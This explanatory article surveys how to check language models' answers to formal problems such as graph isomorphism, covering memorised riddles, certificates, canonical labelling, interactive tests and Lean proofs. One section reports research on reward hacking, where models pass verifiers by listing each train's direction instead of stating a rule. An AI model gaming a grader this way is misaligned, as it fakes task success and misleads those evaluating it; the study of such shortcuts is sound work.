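A test set with only one kind of case may reward the wrong method, such as the program that always answers "non-isomorphic". *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) shows the same problem with memorised answers. The researchers tested nine models on genuine riddles and on versions where the well-known answer no longer applied. They measured memorisation by giving the models the first 40% of a riddle's words and checking how closely the continuation matched the original.

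Greater memorisation was associated with better results on the genuine riddles and worse results on the altered ones. A rise of one standard deviation in memorisation multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on genuine riddles and 0.76 on altered ones. A model with a 50% chance of answering correctly would move to about 59% on genuine riddles and 43% on altered ones. A test with only genuine riddles would therefore favour the models that memorise the most.

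### A grader that accepts a list of names

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. If the program accepts a shortcut, training can reinforce it. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested for such shortcuts using what they call isomorphic perturbation testing. This method grades the same answer twice, the second time after renaming the objects in the problem.

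Their tasks describe trains and ask for a general rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound ones. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A model could answer in two ways:

- "A train is eastbound if it has a red car."
- "Train0 is eastbound and train1 is westbound."

The second answer only lists each train's direction, but it passes a grader that checks whether those directions are right. The researchers then rename train0 as t1 and train1 as t2 without changing the colours. The rule about red cars still works, but the list no longer refers to any train in the problem. An answer that passes before the renaming and fails after it counts as a shortcut.

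The test covered 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The table shows the results on the 250 hardest, in per cent. The first column of results is the total of the shortcuts and the answers that passed both checks.

| Model | Passed the ordinary check | Still passed after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 68 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 30 | 23 |
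| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 77 | 3 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5 nano would have appeared best on these tasks under the ordinary check alone, but its score was close to zero after renaming. When GPT-5 mini reasoned for longer, it used more shortcuts but also found more real rules.

Some shortcuts were hard to spot by eye. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a general rule, that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars. But the rule named individual cars, each belonging to a particular train, so it was still just a list of eastbound trains.

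Helff and colleagues conclude that only models trained with verifiable rewards take shortcuts. None of the models they classed as trained without such rewards took any, but they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. The shortcuts were also unevenly distributed. GPT-5 nano produced 368 of the 500, GPT-5 produced only four, and two OLMo-3 models trained with verifiable rewards produced none.

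Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the ordinary check and one with the renamed check. In the copy trained with the ordinary check, the scores on the two checks separated after about 250 steps, and by the end the ordinary score was about 3.5 points higher on a 10-point scale. In the other copy, the gap stayed near zero. In this setting, the ordinary check caused the shortcuts, but the experiment used only one small model and one run of each kind, so it's unclear how often this happens elsewhere.

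Other findings conflict on how much harm a faulty grader does. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes some findings that training works despite a grader that is wrong up to 20% of the time, with any shortcuts coming from the original model, and others that training amplifies shortcuts that were rare at first. A consistent gap, like the one in the train tasks, may matter more than random errors because a model can learn to exploit it. Graders for programming tasks have similar gaps. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that a grader that runs only the visible tests can reward incorrect code, and proposes searching for such faults before training.

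Isomorphic perturbation testing renames the objects in a problem and checks whether the model's original answer still passes. It works because a correct rule about trains should not mention any particular train. It can't catch a false rule that happens to fit all the examples, since that rule still fits after renaming. It also can't help when the answer is only a label, such as "isomorphic", which contains no node names and so gets the same mark before and after the graphs are renamed. Because the model never sees the renamed problem, the method doesn't test whether the model would give the same answer again.

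### What longer reasoning and disagreement reveal

Some failures do leave traces. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems that nine open reasoning models had all solved. They inserted false facts, wrong steps, random characters or unrelated text partway through each model's correct reasoning, then let the model continue. The models usually recovered, especially if they were larger or the insertion came late. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" often accompanied the recovery, and irrelevant or misleading text could make the reasoning more than 200% longer.

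But rewording the earlier reasoning without changing its meaning made the models express less doubt and write less, and their accuracy fell. Anyone watching for unusually long reasoning would have missed these errors.

The length of a model's reasoning is also a better sign of difficulty than of failure. In the planning tests, both QwQ and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more when the names were scrambled, but QwQ failed most of its renamed puzzles while Gemini solved nearly as many tasks as before. A user who saw only the longer reasoning could not have told the two cases apart.

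Disagreement between repeated answers is another possible warning. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that an answer to a new paraphrase gives more information about a model's uncertainty than another answer to the same wording. Using paraphrases improved calibration without lowering accuracy, whereas raising the temperature improved calibration but made the answers worse. A narrow preference for one answer is also a warning. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, the answers most likely to change after an edit were those the model had preferred most weakly before it.

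The *PotARCin* study compared varied questions with repeated ones on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. Asking five different kinds of question exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while asking one kind five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. The advantage is small and depends on one of the five kinds. When that kind was excluded, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%.

Comparing a model's answers can't reveal an error that it makes every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected almost every relabelled copy, so asking it again, with or without renaming the nodes, would usually have produced the same wrong answer.

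## How can a model's answer to a formal problem be checked?

The most reliable way to check a model's answer to a formal problem is to ask the model for evidence that ordinary software can verify, or to solve the problem with exact software. Both methods work whether the model reasoned, remembered or guessed. Proof checkers can verify proofs of theorems in the same way, as long as the formal statement means what its author intended. Repeating a question with different labels can expose a wrong answer but can't show that an answer is right.

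### Checking a "yes" with a matching

A model that answers "isomorphic" can support its answer with a certificate, in this case a matching of the nodes. For example, one four-cycle has the edges 0-1, 0-3, 1-2 and 2-3, and another has the edges 0-2, 0-3, 1-2 and 1-3. Matching A sends nodes 0, 1, 2 and 3 of the first graph to 2, 0, 3 and 1 in the second, and matching B sends them to 2, 0, 1 and 3. A reader can check either matching by translating each edge of the first graph and looking for the result in the second graph's list.

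| Original edge | Under matching A | Under matching B |
|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0-2, in the list | 0-2, in the list |
| 0-3 | 1-2, in the list | 2-3, not in the list |
| 1-2 | 0-3, in the list | 0-1, not in the list |
| 2-3 | 1-3, in the list | 1-3, in the list |

Matching A proves that the graphs are isomorphic. Matching B fails on two edges, but this shows only that B is wrong, since A works.

The checking program must also confirm that the matching uses every node exactly once and that both graphs have the same number of edges. It then doesn't need to check the pairs without an edge. A one-to-one matching sends different edges to different pairs, so if all m edges of the first graph land on edges of the second, they cover all m edges there. Every pair without an edge must therefore land on a pair without an edge.

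Checking a matching therefore takes one lookup per edge and one per node. A 20-node graph has at most 190 edges, so the check needs at most 190 edge lookups and 20 node lookups, even though there are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible matchings.

Many other formal problems have certificates too. As Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, explain, a yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if there is a fast checking program V such that

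$$\text{the answer to } x \text{ is "yes"} \iff V(x, w) = 1 \text{ for some short } w.$$

Here x is the pair of graphs and w is the matching. For a logical formula, w could be a list of truth values that makes the formula true. A certificate proves only the specific claim it was made for. For example, a chain of edges between two nodes proves that a path exists, but not that this path is the shortest.

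### Why a "no" is harder to prove

Nobody knows a short certificate for "non-isomorphic" that works for every pair of graphs, and nearly all the errors that Thushalika and colleagues observed were false "non-isomorphic" answers. In its best condition, Llama answered "isomorphic" for 7 of 400 non-isomorphic pairs and "non-isomorphic" for 243 of 400 relabelled copies. Requiring a valid matching with every "isomorphic" answer would have caught the 7 false "isomorphic" answers but none of the 243 false "non-isomorphic" ones.

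A user can ask the model for either a matching between the two graphs' nodes or a property on which the graphs differ. The property must not depend on the nodes' names. For example, if one graph has a node with three neighbours and the other has no such node, the graphs are not isomorphic. Showing that node 0 has three neighbours in one graph and two in the other proves nothing, because the name 0 may belong to a different node in each.

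Isomorphic graphs share every property that doesn't depend on how the vertices are named. If a model wrongly says that a relabelled copy is not isomorphic to the original, any difference it cites must therefore be false or depend on the names, and the user can catch either error. If the model gives neither a matching between the vertices nor a valid difference, the user still doesn't know whether the graphs are isomorphic.

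Checking that two graphs differ may take more work than checking a matching between them. To distinguish the six-cycle from the two triangles, a model could point out that only the second graph contains a triangle. Three edge lookups confirm that nodes 0, 1 and 2 form one. Confirming that the six-cycle has none requires checking all 20 sets of three nodes, and a 20-node graph has 1,140 such sets. A program can still do this easily, but some pairs of different graphs have the same values for all the simple counts, so those counts can't distinguish them.

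*Geometric Complexity Theory and Graph Isomorphism* (2026) describes series of increasingly powerful tests, with levels numbered k. Isomorphic graphs pass at every level, while any non-isomorphic pair fails from some level onwards. For graphs with n nodes, a failure at level k generally gives a proof of non-isomorphism of size $n^{O(k)}$. If the exponent were exactly k, a proof for 20-node graphs would have size 400 at level 2 and 64 million at level 6.

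A complete record of an exact algorithm's run is also a proof. The algorithm by Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz returns a matching whenever one exists, so a run that ends without one shows that the graphs are not isomorphic. But the record could have up to $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps, which exceeds the polynomial length that NP allows.

### Testing a "no" with relabelled graphs

Shu and colleagues tested models with a method that can confirm a "no" without a written proof. A program secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its node names and asks the model which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a good enough solver can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the solver can only guess, because both graphs produce the same relabelled versions equally often. The chance of guessing right 24 times in a row is

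$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{24} \approx \frac{1}{17{,}000{,}000}.$$

To tell the six-cycle from the two triangles, the model only has to check whether the relabelled graph is connected. With the two four-cycles, each of the three possible edge sets comes up a third of the time whichever graph the program picked, so no method can identify the picked graph more reliably than guessing.

The program must also sort the edges after renaming them. Otherwise, a model could recognize the source from the edges' original order alone and pass the test even when the graphs are isomorphic.

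A failure doesn't prove that the graphs are isomorphic, because the model may just be bad at recognizing relabelled graphs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rejected nearly every relabelled copy, might fail on both kinds of pair. Its "no" would then remain unconfirmed, which is safer than accepting it.

Shu and colleagues gave ten models 40 tasks with this method and five others that involve several rounds of questions. The models could write and run code but had only ten minutes per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 24 of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 9. Sol made mistakes in following the procedure or using the tools in 17.5% of its runs, and Terra did so in 45%. Sol found the right method in eight of the tasks it failed, and Terra in seven.

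Simple practical advice, such as recording the program's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised Terra's total from 9 to 14. Explaining how each task was constructed and giving a strategy for solving it raised the total to 22.

A certificate can also be hard to find even when it is easy to check. On 18 other tasks, which required a single certificate, Sol solved 12 with tools and 2 without. Requiring evidence will therefore leave some questions unanswered, but a rejected certificate reveals a failure that would go unnoticed if the model gave only a wrong label.

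### Letting exact software decide

Canonical labelling settles both "yes" and "no". It renames the nodes of a graph in a standard way, so that all isomorphic graphs end up with the same written form. One possible standard is to take the edge list that comes first in dictionary order among all relabellings. The four-cycle has three edge lists:

- 0-1, 0-2, 1-3, 2-3
- 0-1, 0-3, 1-2, 2-3
- 0-2, 0-3, 1-2, 1-3

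The edge list at the top comes first, so both four-cycles in the earlier example become that list. The six-cycle becomes 0-1, 0-2, 1-3, 2-4, 3-5, 4-5, while the two triangles become 0-1, 0-2, 1-2, 3-4, 3-5, 4-5. These lists differ at the third edge, so the graphs are not isomorphic.

Trying every relabelling is impractical for 20 nodes. Programs such as nauty start with colour refinement instead. If refinement stops while some nodes still share a colour, the program gives one of them a colour of its own and refines again. If it singles out node 0 in the six-cycle, the other nodes split by distance from it into groups of two, two and one. In the two triangles, nodes 1 and 2 form one group and nodes 3, 4 and 5 another, so the two graphs already look different.

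The program continues until every node has its own colour, which fixes an order for the nodes. It also tries the other nodes it could have singled out, then uses a fixed rule to pick one of the resulting labellings. When it finds a symmetry of the graph, it can skip choices that would only repeat earlier results.

Exact methods can easily test most graphs for isomorphism. *Smoothed Analysis for Distributed MIS* (2026) notes that comparing an arbitrary graph with one drawn at random from all graphs on n nodes takes linear time on average. Even if both graphs are arbitrary, adding a small number of random edges to one of them makes the problem solvable in polynomial time.

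Exact software may have bugs. If it reports "isomorphic", a user can ask it for the matching and check it. For the answer "not isomorphic", *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (Banković, Drecun and Marić, 2021) presents a program that exports a proof that a given labelling is the canonical one. An independent checker verifies the proof. If two graphs have different canonical forms and both proofs pass, the graphs are not isomorphic.

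Thushalika and colleagues suggest canonical labelling as a step before prompting a language model. For graph isomorphism, comparing the two canonically labelled graphs would already give the answer, so no model would be needed. In other graph tasks, the model would receive the same text for every relabelled version of a graph. A model without randomness would then give the same answer each time, though that answer could still be wrong. Software could translate any node names in the answer back to the originals. If the question concerns particular nodes, such as the two ends of a path, the software must mark them before it relabels the graph.

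### Getting the right graph into the software

Exact software gives the right answer only for the graphs it receives. Suppose a model copies the four-cycle into a tool but leaves out the edge 2-3. The tool receives a path with three edges and correctly reports that this path is not isomorphic to the relabelled four-cycle. The user then gets a wrong answer to the original problem from a reliable program, with no error message.

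Even rare copying mistakes add up. If a model copies each edge correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it copies all 30 edges of two 15-edge graphs correctly only 74% of the time.

If the graph is already in a file, the simplest way to avoid copying errors by the model is to pass the file straight to the software. If the graph exists only as prose, someone has to compare the model's version with the text. Counting nodes and edges will catch some omissions.

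If a matching between the two graphs' vertices passes a check against the original edge lists, the graphs are isomorphic, even if the model copied them into the tool incorrectly. A "no" based on the model's copy comes with no matching to check, so a copying error can go undetected.

### Asking again under new names

In consistency testing, the user asks the model the same question about several random relabellings of a problem. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong. The user doesn't need a certificate, an exact solver or the correct answer, but the relabelling must be done properly, which a short program can ensure. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, and Zhou and colleagues used it in their logic experiments.

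How often disagreement between answers exposes an error depends on the model. In its best condition, Llama called 39% of relabelled copies isomorphic. If it had the same independent chance of giving that answer for every version of every isomorphic pair, its answers to five versions would disagree 91% of the time. The same calculation gives only 0.4% for Gemini, and a program that always prints "non-isomorphic" would get every such pair wrong without any disagreement.

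A majority vote could be less accurate than a single answer. On the same assumption, Llama would answer "isomorphic" at least three times out of five for only 30% of isomorphic pairs.

It is better to ask for the matching if at least one of the five answers is "isomorphic". Llama would give at least one such answer for 92% of isomorphic pairs and 8% of non-isomorphic pairs, and checking the matching would reject the false positives. These figures would be less favourable if Llama always accepted some pairs and rejected others, because repeating the question would then add little.

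Questions with known answers show more directly whether a model favours one answer regardless of the question. If a model says that graphs G and H are not isomorphic, the user can relabel the vertices of G and ask whether the copy is isomorphic to G. If the model says no again, its answer about H is weak evidence. The user also needs to test a pair known to be non-isomorphic, since a model that always answers "isomorphic" would pass the first test.

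### What a proof checker guarantees

Some answers are theorems about infinitely many cases, which no program can test one by one, and a written proof may contain a gap. A preprint by Du stated an $n^{O(\log n)}$ bound for graph isomorphism, but Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, who later stated the same bound, found an infinite family of graphs on which one of the preprint's tests fails.

A proof checker catches gaps of this kind. In Lean, one of the best-known checkers, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

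A proof can be formally checked even if nobody understands it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the proof had a Lean certificate, although apparently no human had yet understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

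Some formal proofs are too long for anyone to check by reading. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained with Anthropic's models has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take about 200 days.

Lean can also confirm that a particular graph lacks a property. Rampone (2026), in *Improved bounds for the smallest 4-chromatic graph of girth six*, found a graph with 64 nodes and 152 edges in which every colouring of the nodes with three colours leaves some edge joining two nodes of the same colour. A certificate for a valid colouring would have needed 64 entries, one colour per node, whereas the certificate that none exists has 219,532 nodes. A checker proved correct in Lean verified that certificate.

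### When the formal statement is the wrong one

The kernel can't tell whether a formal statement expresses what its author had in mind. Suppose someone defines two graphs as isomorphic if a one-to-one matching φ of all their nodes satisfies, for every pair of nodes u and v,

$$(u,v) \in E_1 \rightarrow (\phi(u),\phi(v)) \in E_2.$$

The correct definition of isomorphism has a double arrow, meaning that two vertices share an edge if and only if their images do. With a single arrow, edges only have to map to edges, so Lean would accept a proof that the four-cycle is "isomorphic" to the graph on four vertices with all six possible edges. The proof would be valid, but it would not show that the graphs are isomorphic in the usual sense.

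A formal statement can also be empty, meaning that nothing satisfies its assumptions. For example, a theorem might cover all finite graphs in which exactly one node has an odd number of neighbours. No such graph exists, because each edge adds two to the sum of the degrees, so the number of nodes with odd degree is always even. Lean would therefore accept a proof of any conclusion about these graphs.

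Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results in OpenAI's October release, which covered 372 open problems, came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These corrections cover errors of any kind, so they don't show how often a formal statement was wrong.

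Checking the formal statement usually takes far less reading than checking the proof. One of the October papers, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, is 199 pages long, but its formal statement is nine lines. The statement uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and Leech and colleagues say this leaves little room for manipulation. For the ten results OpenAI announced in August, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages.

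The reader also has to check any new definitions in a statement, and small examples help. A correct definition of isomorphism should accept the two four-cycles. It should reject the six-cycle paired with the two triangles, and the four-cycle paired with the graph that has all six edges. The version with a single arrow handles the first two pairs correctly but wrongly accepts the last.

Consistently renaming the variables in a theorem doesn't affect whether Lean accepts a given proof, because the kernel ignores their names. Renaming might still affect whether a language model finds a proof. To measure this, an experimenter could give a model the same theorems under several sets of names and count the accepted proofs. But a model that failed because of the new names would have no accepted proof, so the failure would not be silent.

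### Which check to use

When the graphs already exist as data, exact software is the practical way to test whether they are isomorphic, because it settles both "yes" and "no" without the model. The table ranks the checks by how much a user must still take on trust, from least to most.

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| A matching or a differing property, verified on the original graphs | That the answer is right | Anything, if the model finds neither |
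| Exact software, run on the original graphs | The answer, whether "yes" or "no" | That the software has no bugs, unless it exports a proof |
| 24 questions about the source of a relabelled graph | That the graphs almost certainly differ | That they are isomorphic, if the model fails |
| A Lean proof | That the formal statement is true | That the statement is the intended one |
| Exact software, run on the model's copy of the graphs | The answer for the copied graphs | That the model copied them correctly |
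| Questions with known answers | That the model has a fixed preference or makes other errors | That its answer to a new question is right |
| The same question under several relabellings | That at least one answer is wrong, if they disagree | That the answer is right, if they agree |
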